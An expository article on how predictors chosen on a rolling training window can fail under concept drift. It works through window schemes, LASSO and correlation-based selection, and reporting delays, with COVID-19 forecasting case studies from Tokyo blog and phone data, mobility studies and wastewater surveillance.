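# Feature selection under concept drift: why predictors chosen on a rolling training window can fail in the test period

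## Rolling windows, feature selection and drift: the basic terms

Feature selection is the step in building a forecasting model where the forecaster chooses which of many available data series the model will use. Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data, so relations found in past data may no longer hold in new data. If a forecaster selects inputs using recent data and conditions then change, an input that was useful in the past data may carry no information about the forecast period.

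Suppose a public health office wants to forecast next week's influenza cases. It has weekly search volumes for forty terms, such as "fever" and "sore throat", and it trains its model on only the last twelve weeks. Next week's case count is the *target*. Each search series is a *predictor*, also called a *feature*. The *horizon* is how far ahead the forecast looks, here one week. The twelve weeks are the *training window*. The *test period* is the weeks after the training window for which the office compares its forecasts with the actual counts.

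Case counts rarely arrive immediately. The *reporting delay* is the time between an event and the arrival of its recorded value. If the delay is two weeks, then at the end of week 30 the office has searches up to week 30 but cases only up to week 28. An estimate for week 29 or 30, when people have already fallen ill but the counts are incomplete, is a *nowcast*. An estimate for week 31 is a *forecast*. The newest count in the training window is then three weeks older than the forecast week (one week of horizon plus two weeks of delay). Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* that late true values also delay every later correction of the model.

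Forecasters use windows because old data may describe conditions that no longer hold. Counts from three winters ago may reflect a different virus strain, or a time when people used different search terms.

West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, define the usual schemes for choosing training data. Let R be the number of periods in the first training set and t the current period. A *fixed* scheme estimates the model once, on periods 1 to R, and keeps those coefficients for every later forecast. A *rolling* scheme re-estimates the model each period on the R most recent periods, from t − R + 1 to t. A *recursive* scheme, or *expanding window*, re-estimates it each period on all the data from 1 to t. With R = 12 and no reporting delay, the office in week 30 would use coefficients estimated on weeks 1 to 12 under the fixed scheme, 19 to 30 under the rolling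 scheme and 1 to 30 under the recursive scheme. All three schemes use the newest search volumes to make the forecast; they differ only in the data used to estimate the coefficients.

### Three ways to select predictors

Twelve weeks of data are too few to estimate forty coefficients by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. The method has no unique solution when coefficients outnumber observations. The office also cannot try every subset of the forty predictors, because there are about 1.1 trillion, so it needs a faster way to choose among them.

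The simplest method ranks the predictors by correlation. For each predictor Xᵢ, the office computes the Pearson coefficient R(i) = cov(Xᵢ, Y) / √(var(Xᵢ) var(Y)), squares it, sorts the results and keeps the top few. The square is the share of the target's variance explained by a linear fit on that predictor alone. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, say that ranking is fast and somewhat resistant to overfitting, meaning the fitting of noise. But the coefficient measures only linear association, and ranking scores each predictor separately. If "fever" and "high temperature" rise and fall together, both will rank high, though the second adds little to the first.

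LASSO, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", estimates the coefficients and selects the predictors in one step. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it as least squares with a cap on the sum of the absolute coefficients. The equivalent penalised form, which the online chapter *Lasso Regression* uses, is to choose the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

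Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ βⱼxₜⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yₜ is the target in week t, xₜⱼ is the value of predictor j in that week, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a coefficient away from zero by a small amount costs λ times that amount. If the squared error falls by less than this, the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the predictor is out of the model. For predictors that are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, Tibshirani gives the result as a formula: LASSO takes the ordinary least-squares coefficient, moves it towards zero by a constant γ, and stops at zero. With γ = 0.3, a coefficient of 0.9 becomes 0.6 and one of 0.2 becomes 0. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared coefficients, divides them by a constant instead, so they get smaller but hardly ever vanish. In Tibshirani's own example, on prostate cancer patients, LASSO kept three of eight clinical measures.

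Importance scores come from random forests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data that leaves some rows out. To score a predictor, Breiman, in *Random Forests*, shuffles its values among the left-out rows, runs those rows through the trees again and records how much the error rises. Unlike a correlation, the score can pick up curved relations and interactions between predictors, but it handles overlap between predictors poorly. On a set of diabetes records, the top-ranked variable alone gave an error rate of 29.7%. Adding the second-ranked variable lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two carried much of the same information, while adding the third-ranked variable instead lowered it to 26.4%.

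Correlations, LASSO coefficients and importance scores measure how useful a predictor was in the training window. They apply to the test period only if the relation between the predictor and the target stays the same.

When the window moves on, the office can either refit or reselect. *Refitting* means estimating the coefficients of the same terms on the new window. *Reselection* means choosing a new set from all forty terms. Refitting can shrink the coefficient of a term that has stopped being predictive, but it cannot add a term that has become predictive. Running LASSO again on all forty terms reselects and refits at once. However, a set chosen on twelve weeks of data can change from one week to the next through noise alone. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, therefore recommend that evaluators measure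 the stability of the chosen set as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

### Concept drift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) of the predictors X and the target Y describes how often each combination of search volumes and case counts occurs. Concept drift has occurred between two times if this distribution differs between them. The joint distribution is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), and it matters a good deal which of these has changed.

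P(X) is the distribution of the predictors. If a cold spell brings more searches for every symptom, but a given volume of searches still goes with the same number of cases, only P(X) has changed. This is *virtual drift*, also called *covariate shift*. P(Y|X) is the distribution of the target given the predictors. If news coverage sends healthy people to look up symptoms, the same search volume now goes with fewer cases, and the old coefficients are wrong. This is *real drift*. The office can notice a change in P(X) from the searches alone, as they come in, but it normally needs the case counts, which arrive late, to notice a change in P(Y|X).

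These definitions describe distributions and leave causes aside. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) argue that causes matter because changes with different causes can look alike in P(X, Y) but call for different responses. In one of their examples, severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the association between treatment and recovery changes too, although the treatment works as before. A model without data on severity will show real drift, and no one could tell from its data that the effect of the treatment has stayed the same.

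Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In *abrupt* drift, one distribution replaces another at a single point, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration, an example from Gama and colleagues. In *gradual* drift, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it, the old and new distributions coexist for a while and the new one supplies a growing share of the observations. Many authors distinguish *incremental* drift, a slow continuous change such as sensor wear. In *recurring* drift, old conditions return. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport use, which follows one pattern on weekdays and another at weekends. Influenza seasons are another example. Recurrence weakens the case for short windows, because last winter may be a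 better guide to this winter than last summer is. A single odd week is an outlier rather than drift, but the two are hard to tell apart during that week.

### Relevance and feature drift

So far "useful" has been an informal word. Barddal, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Feature Drift Adaptation*, use a formal definition of relevance. Let D be the set of all features. A feature Dᵢ is relevant if there is some subset S′ of the other features for which

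P(Y | Dᵢ, S′) ≠ P(Y | S′)

A feature Dᵢ is relevant if knowing its value changes the distribution of the target, given some (possibly empty) set S′ of the other features. If no such set exists, the feature is irrelevant. The definition is broad because one such set is enough. It includes features that are useless alone but useful in combination with others. Total search traffic may have no relation to influenza, yet it helps the office judge whether 5,000 searches for "fever" is a lot. The definition also includes a near-copy of another feature, since the copy is informative as long as the original is not in S′. Such a feature is relevant but *redundant*, and a good selection method may rightly leave it out.

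*Feature drift* has occurred between two times if some feature is relevant at one of them but not at the other. It is one kind of concept drift, but concept drift can be severe without it. For example, if a predictor's coefficient changes from +2 to −2, forecasts that use the old coefficient will be badly wrong, but the predictor is as relevant as before and refitting the model is enough. Relevance in this sense is all or nothing, so a predictor that has lost nine tenths of its effect has not undergone feature drift, even if a forecaster would want to drop it. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) uses the term differently, applying it to features whose own distribution changes, which is closer to virtual drift.

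A standard example is a collection of 9,324 e-mails with 39,917 features, each recording whether a certain word is present. Around the 1,500th message, the words "directed" and "info" begin to trade places as signs of spam. Accuracy on these messages dropped by 60% during the change and recovered slowly, as reported in *Analyzing the Impact of Feature Drifts in Streaming Learning* (Barddal, Gomes and Enembreck, 2015).

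They also built artificial data in which the cause is certain. Each record had ten features, only two of which determined its class, and the relevant pair changed halfway through the 50,000 records. The accuracy of both classifiers they tried fell by about 20%, whether the change was sudden or gradual. One of them, a naive Bayes classifier, had still not fully recovered by the end. This would be expected, since it keeps a running tally of all past records, much like an expanding window. Replacing every relevant feature is a harsh test, so the results are better evidence that the damage can last than of how large it usually is.

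### Structural breaks, bias and variance

Econometricians study the same problem as *structural breaks*, which are abrupt, lasting changes in a model's parameters. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reviews their evidence, some of which amounts to feature drift. Oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices in the 1970s but later lost that role. The predictors that would have helped forecast the 2007–09 recession differed from those that work in normal times. Rossi cautions that a break in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. For example, forecasts can get worse because the target has become more volatile, even if every coefficient stays the same. She therefore advises forecasters to track how well a model predicts over time instead of testing its parameters for breaks.

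How much harm a break does depends partly on the window. The standard way to analyze this is to split the forecast error into parts. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared forecast errors. Part of it is noise that no model could predict, and the rest comes from the model and is the sum of squared *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the difference between a method's average forecast and the true expected value. Variance is how much the forecast would scatter if the office could draw its training data again.

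A very simple forecast is the average weekly count over the window. Suppose that weekly counts vary independently around their mean with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 cases), and that the mean rose from 100 to 130 six weeks ago. A four-week window contains only data from after the rise, so its average is unbiased and has a variance of 400/4 = 100. The average over a twelve-week window has a variance of only 400/12, or about 33, but half its weeks predate the rise. Its expected value is therefore 115, which is 15 too low and adds 225 in squared bias.

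| Change in the mean | Window | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 130 | 4 weeks | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 100 to 130 | 12 weeks | 225 | 33 | 400 | 658 |
| 100 to 110 | 4 weeks | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 100 to 110 | 12 weeks | 25 | 33 | 400 | 458 |

The short window does better after the large rise, but the long window does better after the small one, even though half its data are out of date. The economists Clark and McCracken also describe the choice between rolling and expanding windows as a trade-off between bias and variance.

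Choosing the number of predictors involves a similar trade-off. In a least-squares regression, the variance of the fitted values, averaged over the window, equals the noise variance times the number of coefficients divided by the number of weeks. With twelve weeks and a noise variance of 400, this average is 100 for three coefficients and 200 for six. Keeping an irrelevant predictor therefore adds variance, but leaving out a relevant one adds bias. Tibshirani argued for LASSO on the grounds that accepting a little bias can reduce the variance enough to make predictions more accurate overall.

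## How a rolling window carries an outdated predictor into the test period

A rolling window that spans a change contains older weeks, in which the predictor tracked the target, and newer weeks, in which it does not. Least squares fits a single coefficient to all of them. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out that a rolling regression assumes constant coefficients within each window but lets them change freely between windows. If the true coefficient changes inside the window, the estimate mixes the old and new values, and the forecasts use that estimate.

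### How slowly the old coefficient fades

Suppose the office uses a single search term, "fever", and measures searches and cases as deviations from their means. Before the change, cases follow yₜ = b xₜ + eₜ, where xₜ is the search volume available for forecasting week t and eₜ is noise. After the change the coefficient is zero, so yₜ = eₜ. Least squares estimates the coefficient by dividing the sum of xₜyₜ over the window by the sum of xₜ². In the old weeks xₜyₜ equals b xₜ² plus a noise term, and in the new weeks it is noise alone. The noise terms average to zero, so the expected estimate is

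b × (sum of xₜ² over the old weeks) / (sum of xₜ² over all weeks in the window)

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) derives this weight for a regression with one predictor, assuming that the predictor is independent of the noise in every period.

Let f be the share of the window that lies after the change, and b the old coefficient. If the predictor's mean and variance stay the same, the weeks before the change account for about 1 − f of the sum of squares, and the estimate is about (1 − f)b. With a twelve-week window, the estimate is three quarters of the old coefficient three weeks after the change and half after six weeks. It reaches zero only when the last old week drops out.

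The condition on the variance matters in an epidemic. Suppose the old part of the window contains a wave, with large swings in searches, and the new part is quiet, so that the variance of the predictor falls from 4 to 1. When half of the window is new, the old weeks supply 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the sum of squares, and the estimate is 0.8b instead of the 0.5b that equal variances would give. One large wave can dominate the estimate until its weeks leave the window. A rolling window gives each observation full weight until it leaves and none afterward. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that rolling estimates jump for this reason whenever an influential observation enters or leaves.

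### Late exit and late entry

The same arithmetic governs selection. Let b = 1, let the predictor have a variance of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose that the office keeps any predictor whose correlation with the target over the window is above 0.5. The covariance of "fever" with cases over the window is 1 − f. The variance of cases is (1 − f) + 0.25, provided their mean does not change. The correlation is therefore

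(1 − f) / √(1.25 − f)

Before the change, the correlation between "fever" and the target over the training window is 0.89. It falls to the selection cutoff of 0.5 when about 60% of the window comes from after the change, so the office keeps using a worthless predictor until then. In a twelve-week window, "fever" is still selected with seven new weeks of data and is dropped with eight. In a 52-week window, it is dropped in the 31st week after the change.

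A rolling window is also late to add a predictor that becomes relevant. If the predictor's coefficient rises from 0 to 1, its correlation over the window is f / √(f + 0.25), where f is the share of the window after the change. The correlation passes 0.5 when f is about 0.4, so the office adds the predictor in the fifth week after the change with a twelve-week window and in the 22nd with a 52-week window.

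The table follows the twelve-week window. The last column covers a separate case in which another term becomes relevant. The squared errors exclude the coefficient's sampling error.

| New weeks in the window | Coefficient of "fever" | Correlation of "fever" with cases | Squared forecast error under the rule | Correlation of a newly relevant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
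| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.25 (dropped) | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

Immediately after the change, the forecasts have a squared error of 1.25, five times the noise variance of 0.25. The fit inside the window doesn't reveal this increase, because every week in it still follows the old relation and the squared error there is 0.25. The forecast error then falls as refitting lowers the coefficient, but in the seventh week it is still about 70% higher than it would be without the predictor.

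A different threshold does not solve the problem. With a cut-off of 0.7, "fever" leaves after a third of the window has turned over, but a newly relevant term enters only after two thirds. With a cut-off of 0.3, exit takes roughly 80% of the window and entry roughly 20%. In this example the two shares always add up to the whole window, so the office can only make exit faster by making entry slower. LASSO behaves similarly. If it shrinks every coefficient towards zero by 0.3, it drops "fever" when 1 − f falls below 0.3, which happens in the ninth week of twelve.

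If one term replaces another in the same week, the model can temporarily have no predictor. The variance of cases then stays at 1.25 throughout. The old term fails once 44% of the window is new, but its replacement does not pass until 56% is new. With a twelve-week window, neither term is in the model when exactly six weeks are new.

These dates are averages. With twelve observations, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so chance can move the exit by several weeks in either direction. The exit also depends on the predictor's variance. If the variance falls from 4 to 1 at the change, as in the wave example, "fever" passes the test for ten weeks instead of seven. An expanding window responds far more slowly than any of these. If the office had three years of data when the change came, it would need another 230 weeks before 60% of its data was new.

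### The blind weeks after a change

The count of new weeks so far includes only those whose case numbers have reached the office. A forecast for week s, with horizon h and reporting delay d, can use case counts only up to week s − h − d. If the change takes effect in week c, the first forecast that can use case counts from the new conditions is for week c + h + d. For the h + d weeks before that, the office forecasts with a model fitted entirely to the old conditions. Shortening the window does not help, because even the shortest window contains no case counts from the new conditions. Pesaran and Timmermann exclude this situation by assuming that no break occurs in the forecast period, and remark that otherwise a forecaster would have to consider what the new coefficients might be.

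With a one-week horizon and a two-week delay, the office has no training data from after the change for three weeks. "Fever" then passes the correlation test for another seven weeks, so the office uses a worthless predictor in its forecasts for ten weeks. With a 52-week window, the total is 33 weeks.

Models that forecast several steps at once have a longer blind period. A model that forecasts the next H values together must wait until all H are known before it can learn from a complete example, so its newest complete example is H steps old even when reporting is immediate. In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) tried to measure the effect of this delay. They updated three neural forecasting models step by step on five datasets, including weather, electricity and road traffic. One version of each model learned from the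 newest complete example. The other learned from the example one step back, which would be impossible in real forecasting because most of its target values are still in the future.

The mean squared error of the realistic version averaged 107% higher. The gap also tended to grow with the horizon. For PatchTST, one of the models, it was 35% on the weather data at 24 steps and 130% at 96 steps, although it never exceeded 3% on one of the electricity datasets. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift during the delay, but some of it must have a simpler cause. At 96 steps, the infeasible version has just trained on 95 of the 96 values it then forecasts, which would help it even if nothing had drifted. The 107% is better read as an upper bound on the error the delay adds than as an estimate of it.

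Several groups have tried to shorten the lag. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that train on partial or provisional targets before the complete ones arrive, and others that adjust the model using only the newest inputs. Zhao and Shen's PROCEED compares the current inputs with the most recent complete data and rescales the model's parameters according to the difference. It reduced the average error of the forecasting models by 21.9%. Li and colleagues' method makes the comparison separately for several learned components of the inputs, and had a lower squared error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings.

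It is unclear how much of this applies to the public health office. In these experiments the inputs are past values of the series the model forecasts, so a change in the target soon shows up in the inputs. But a search term can stop predicting cases while its search volume stays normal. The office then has to wait for the case counts to learn of the change.

### Changed coefficients, vanishing series and targets out of range

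The algebra above describes the simplest form of real drift, a changed coefficient. Forecasts can also fail because the predictor series dwindles to nothing or because the target moves outside the range of the training data. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses the term "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and target.

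A search series can fall to near zero when, for example, people stop searching for "fever" and search for the name of a new strain instead. The model then multiplies a search volume near zero by the old coefficient and forecasts few cases, regardless of how many people are infected. Refitting does not correct the coefficient according to the (1 − f) formula, because the predictor's mean has changed and the estimate now also depends on how average searches and average cases changed between the two parts of the window. If cases rose while searches fell, this lowers the coefficient and can make it negative, in which case the model forecasts more cases when there are fewer searches.

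A linear regression can predict target values outside its training range by extending its fitted line, but a random forest cannot predict outside that range. Each of its trees sorts the training observations into groups and predicts the average target value of a group, so no forecast can be higher than the highest target value in the training data. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) reports this problem in predictions of corn yields in Iowa. Some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data, and a random forest did no better than multivariate linear regression. In the simulations of *Progression* (2024), which moved the test data well beyond the training range, an ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario, while variants that extrapolate did much better.

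A target can move far beyond its range in the training window, as daily new COVID-19 cases did in Tokyo. They peaked at 2,459 in January 2021, 5,807 in August 2021, 20,642 in February 2022 and 39,534 in July 2022, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Comparison of the 3rd, 5th, 6th, and 7th Waves (Summary)* (2022). A random forest fitted to daily counts up to the spring of 2021 could not have forecast more than 2,459, about a sixteenth of the last peak. One workaround is to forecast the change from one observation to the next and add it to the latest count. *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations* does this for its tree-based models, on the grounds that the training data represent such changes better than the levels.

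### Blog words and phone locations in Tokyo

*A Forecast Model for COVID-19 Spread Trends Using Blog and GPS Data* (Susuta, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) shows all of this happening to a real set of predictors in the same epidemic. The researchers wanted to forecast infections in Greater Tokyo (Tokyo and seven other prefectures) at least seven days ahead. Their target was the natural logarithm of new cases over the previous seven days. They started with 632 candidate predictors. 600 were daily frequencies of words that Japanese bloggers used in connection with "corona", and the other 32 used the phone locations of about 400,000 people to count how many were at home, at work, on the move or staying elsewhere. Infections take time to appear in official counts, so the researchers tried each series at every lag from 7 to 28 days, which gave 13,904 lagged series.

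They narrowed these down in stages:

- They removed rare words, and words with a single sharp peak such as "Olympics". This left 365 predictors.
- They marked each day of each series as part of an upward or a downward trend, correlated these marks with those of the case series, and kept the best lag for each predictor. After they had dropped the weakest, 330 remained.
- They ranked the survivors by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size, and kept 94.
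- They grouped predictors that moved together and kept the strongest in each group, so that "hospitalisation" stayed and "patients" went. This left 12.
- They dropped five whose correlation with cases another predictor could explain, which left 7.

As a last check, they compared the fit of the seven predictors with that of random series made by shuffling the predictors' day-to-day changes. The real predictors fit better, so all seven stayed. Six were words: "disaster", "strain", "spread", "hospitalisation", "impact" and "cancellation". The seventh was the number of people on the move between 18:00 and midnight. "Disaster", "hospitalisation" and "spread" had the largest coefficients, at 2.48, 1.18 and 0.95.

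Susuta and colleagues estimated these coefficients once, on data from June 2020 to May 2021, and tested the model from June 2021 to 12 October 2022. This is a fixed scheme, as defined earlier, so f stays at zero however long the test lasts. The mean absolute error was 0.189 in training. For the test period, the paper gives 2.504 in its text and 2.360 in its model comparison table, without explaining the discrepancy. Both figures are more than twelve times the training error.

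Because the target is a logarithm, an error of 0.189 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of e^0.189, or about 1.2 (roughly 20%). Errors of 2.360 and 2.504 mean factors of about 10.6 and 12. With either of these larger errors, a hospital preparing for 1,000 patients might get 100 or 10,000.

The model forecast the fifth wave, in the summer of 2021, fairly well, including the timing and height of the peak, and went badly wrong only afterwards. It had also passed a demanding selection procedure, including the check against random series, but such a check can only show that the predictors fitted the training year better than chance would, not that the relation will last.

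The clearest single cause is that bloggers used the word "spread" much less after January 2022, while infections climbed to new records. With a coefficient of 0.95, each one-unit decline in that series divides the forecast number of cases by about 2.6. Susuta and colleagues report that the other leading predictors also lost influence, and that the predictors sometimes fell while the target rose. They also point out that the model had no variable for the more transmissible Omicron variant.

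Meanwhile the target had left its training range. The prefecture's July 2022 peak was about 16 times its January 2021 peak, a difference of 2.8 on the logarithmic scale. A linear model can extrapolate that far only if its predictors rise far enough, and these were falling. The definition of the target may also have changed slightly near the end of the test period. Sato, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 in Japan*, record that from 26 September 2022 doctors had to file individual notifications only for older and higher-risk patients. The authorities still counted total cases by other means, and only the last 17 days of the test period fall after that date, so the change can explain very little of the error.

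There is less evidence that the coefficients of the words changed. Susuta and colleagues also measured how often the forecasts and the actual cases trended in the same direction. This accuracy was 0.766 in training and 0.774 in the test period, so the words still rose and fell with the waves, but no longer by the right amount. The phone data series seldom collapsed as the word counts did, but their correlation with cases became less stable after the fifth wave, which looks more like a changed coefficient.

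### What reselection achieved in Tokyo

For their second model, Susuta and colleagues forecast each wave by repeating the whole selection on the two waves before it and estimating new coefficients. This amounts to a two-wave rolling window that moves one wave at a time.

| Test-period result | Fixed model | Model reselected for each wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (logarithm) | 2.360 | 2.012 |
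| The same error as a factor | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| Accuracy on direction, 7 days ahead | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Accuracy on direction, 14 days ahead | 0.705 | 0.784 |
| Accuracy on direction, 21 days ahead | 0.657 | 0.752 |

The reselected model made far fewer mistakes about direction than either the fixed model or a rule of always naming the more common direction, which would have been right on about 60% of days. It also kept its lead at the longer horizons. The paper's abstract describes this result as approximately 90% accuracy in forecasting infection rates, but the figure is for predicting whether cases were in a rising or a falling phase. The reselected model's forecasts of the number of cases were still typically wrong by a factor of seven or eight.

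The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reselection, because the second model had new predictors, new coefficients and more recent data. A third model that kept the original seven predictors but refitted their coefficients for each wave would have shown how much each change contributed, but the paper does not include one.

The model used seven predictors for the fifth wave, five for the sixth and seven for the seventh, and none of the nineteen appears twice. "PCR test" had the largest coefficient in the fifth wave, "COVID-19" in the sixth and "positive" in the seventh. Susuta and colleagues take this as a sign that bloggers' interests were changing. That is plausible, but noise could also change many of the predictors when they are selected from hundreds of overlapping words.

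Starting afresh did not protect the model from vanishing series. Its forecasts for the seventh wave were too high because several words with negative coefficients became rarer and so lowered the forecast less, while the word "positive", with a coefficient of 6.92, remained as common as before. In this case there was a warning in the training data, because the predictors for that wave had failed to fit significantly better than random series in the last step of the selection.

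The update schedule adds to the problem because each model learns only from completed waves and so has no case counts from the wave it forecasts. If a new variant changes the relation between a predictor and case counts at the start of a wave, no forecast for that wave can reflect the change. The next wave's model is trained on data from after the change, but also on an older wave from before it. The model for the seventh wave, for instance, learned from the fifth, which was mostly the Delta variant, and the sixth, which was Omicron.

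The results also depend partly on hindsight, because Susuta and colleagues used the complete case series to mark the boundaries between waves. Their method comes from *Segmentation of time series in up- and down-trends using the epsilon-tau procedure* (Yamashita Rios de Sousa, Takayasu and Takayasu, 2020), which developed it for exchange rates. It tracks the highest value so far in a rising series and treats the rise as over when the series has fallen by a set amount, or when a set number of periods, τ, has passed without a new high. It then dates the end of the rise to that high. An analyst may therefore need up to τ further observations to learn that a trend has ended, and in the Tokyo study τ was 28 days. The accuracy on direction has the same limitation, because the researchers applied the method to the forecasts too. A health official looking at the latest forecast would not yet know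 whether the method would class that day as rising or falling.

For real-time use, Susuta and colleagues propose forecasting with the model from the last two completed waves until cases have risen or fallen for 28 days in a row, and only then setting the wave boundary and retraining. They did not test this rule. Taken literally, it is stricter than the method behind the published results, because one day's movement in the wrong direction would restart the count. Even without interruptions, the older model would have produced the forecasts for most of the sixth wave's rise, since the surge began just before the new year of 2022 and cases in Tokyo peaked on 5 February.

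## What changes in an epidemic or a society when a predictor stops working

Two problems arose for the Tokyo model at about the same time: bloggers used the word "spread" less, and the Omicron variant arrived. A model's errors show that a relation has changed, but not which event changed it. Studies that follow one predictor for a long time separate the causes better, but seldom completely.

### Movement and infection

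In the spring of 2020, phone location data looked like an excellent predictor of COVID-19 case growth. When people made fewer trips, they met fewer others, and case growth slowed a week or two later. Badr and colleagues found a strong correlation between movement and case growth in the United States, using data up to 20 April.

*Associations between phone mobility data and COVID-19 cases* (Gatalo, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) did a similar analysis with three phone-based measures: distance travelled, visits to non-essential places and the density of encounters. Across counties, the correlation with case growth was around 0.6 between 27 March and 20 April. In two later periods, 21 April to 24 May and 25 May to 22 July, it was 0.11 or less for all three measures. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* reports that the group behind the original finding later extended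 its data to September and found no linear association after April.

A correlation can also fall because the predictor varies less, even if its coefficient stays the same. Movement varied much more during the first lockdowns than afterwards. But if the coefficient and the noise had stayed constant, the standard deviation of movement would have had to fall to about a seventh of its earlier value for the correlation to drop from 0.6 to 0.11. That seems too large a fall for reduced variation to be the whole explanation.

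Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, tested for a change in the coefficient directly, in 52 countries. Their model was

log Rₜ = log R₀ − β(1 − mₜ)

where Rₜ is the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect, mₜ is movement as a share of its level before the pandemic, R₀ is the value of Rₜ at normal movement, and β measures how strongly transmission depends on movement. They fitted the model to daily deaths, allowing for the delay between infection and death. A second version let R₀ and β change once, on a date that the model estimated from the data. This version fitted substantially better in 42 of the 52 countries.

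In countries where the relation between movement and transmission changed, movement explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% after. These figures describe the fit to past deaths, so they don't directly measure forecast accuracy. The change in the coefficients is easier to interpret. In the United Kingdom, movement initially had to fall by 43% to bring Rₜ down to 1, the level below which an epidemic shrinks. After a change in about the second half of May 2020, a fall of 18% was enough. With movement 30% below normal, the old relation would therefore have predicted a growing epidemic and the new one a shrinking epidemic.

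The link between movement and infection growth changed at different times in different places. In *It’s complicated*, Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021) modelled weekly growth in infections in 2,951 US counties from February 2020 to February 2021. They combined six Google measures of movement into one and estimated its coefficient separately for each group of neighbouring counties in each of four 13-week periods. In the most populous areas, the link was strong until May 2020, faded over the summer and autumn, returned briefly in the winter and then weakened again. It was strongest at the start in New York, but in Green Bay, Wisconsin, it was strong only from the second period on.

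A model with one constant coefficient per area would have made New York and Green Bay look very similar. It also explained only 20% of the variation in growth, compared with 26% for the model with four periods. But when Jewell and colleagues went further and let the coefficient change every month, the estimates swung widely and the model appeared to overfit.

The studies agree that the link weakened in the spring of 2020 but disagree on the month. Gatalo and colleagues found it weak from 21 April, while Jewell and colleagues' model fitted best in April and May. Some of this uncertainty arises because both groups chose the boundaries of their periods in advance. Jewell and colleagues, for example, ended their first period on 23 May, so they could not have detected a change in the coefficient before then.

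The most likely explanation is that trips became less risky because people wore masks, kept their distance and avoided crowds, none of which phones record. Data from 99 countries in *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data* (Bergman and Fishman, 2023) support this explanation, since the link between movement and transmission was weaker in places with mask rules. But masks also make the early results harder to interpret. US health authorities began recommending them on 4 April 2020, just as movement was collapsing, so some of the apparent effect of staying at home may have come from masks. Gatalo and colleagues also point to the change of season.

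The choice of measure matters too. Nearly every measure of movement fell together during the lockdown, so any of them would have worked as a predictor. Jewell and colleagues compared the share of phones that stayed at home all day with Google's six measures and found high correlations from March to June 2020 that weakened afterwards. *Novel mobility index tracks COVID-19 transmission following stay-at-home orders* reports that, in four Midwestern states, the share of phones leaving home was not associated with cases after the orders expired, but an index built from several measures still was.

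Phone data may have remained useful to forecasters who used measures closer to contact between people. In *Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data*, Klein, Zenteno and colleagues (2023) predicted admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals up to April 2021. They measured commuting, distance travelled and how often two phones spent at least 15 minutes in the same square of about 25 by 25 metres. They report that these data allowed accurate forecasts 21 days ahead. Their model also used past admissions and the share of tests that were positive, and their data end before the Delta wave, so the result shows only that phone data could still help in the first year.

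### New variants and growing immunity

Infected people shed the virus's genetic material into sewage, where laboratories can measure it whether or not anyone has taken a test. Forecasters can use these measurements to predict hospital admissions. The relation between the two depends on how much virus each infected person sheds and what share of infected people become seriously ill, and a new variant can change both.

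In *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations*, Mustapha, Choi and colleagues (2025) divided weekly admissions per million people by the wastewater level, scaled so that each country's highest level was 1. The table lists the Omicron subvariants in order of appearance, with the median ratio while each was dominant. Because of the scaling, the ratios can be compared only within a column.

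| Dominant subvariant | United States | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA.1 | 393 | 613 | 192 |
| BA.2 | 369 | 757 | 227 |
| BA.4/5 | 293 | 999 | 138 |
| XBB | 239 | 832 | 173 |
| JN.1 | 167 | 825 | 225 |

In the United States, a forecaster who still used the BA.1 ratio in the JN.1 period would have predicted more than twice as many admissions as occurred. Yet the correlation between wastewater and admissions was at least 0.91 within every subvariant period, so this was real drift without feature drift. A forecaster who selected predictors by correlation would have been right to keep wastewater each time, but would have needed to refit its coefficient.

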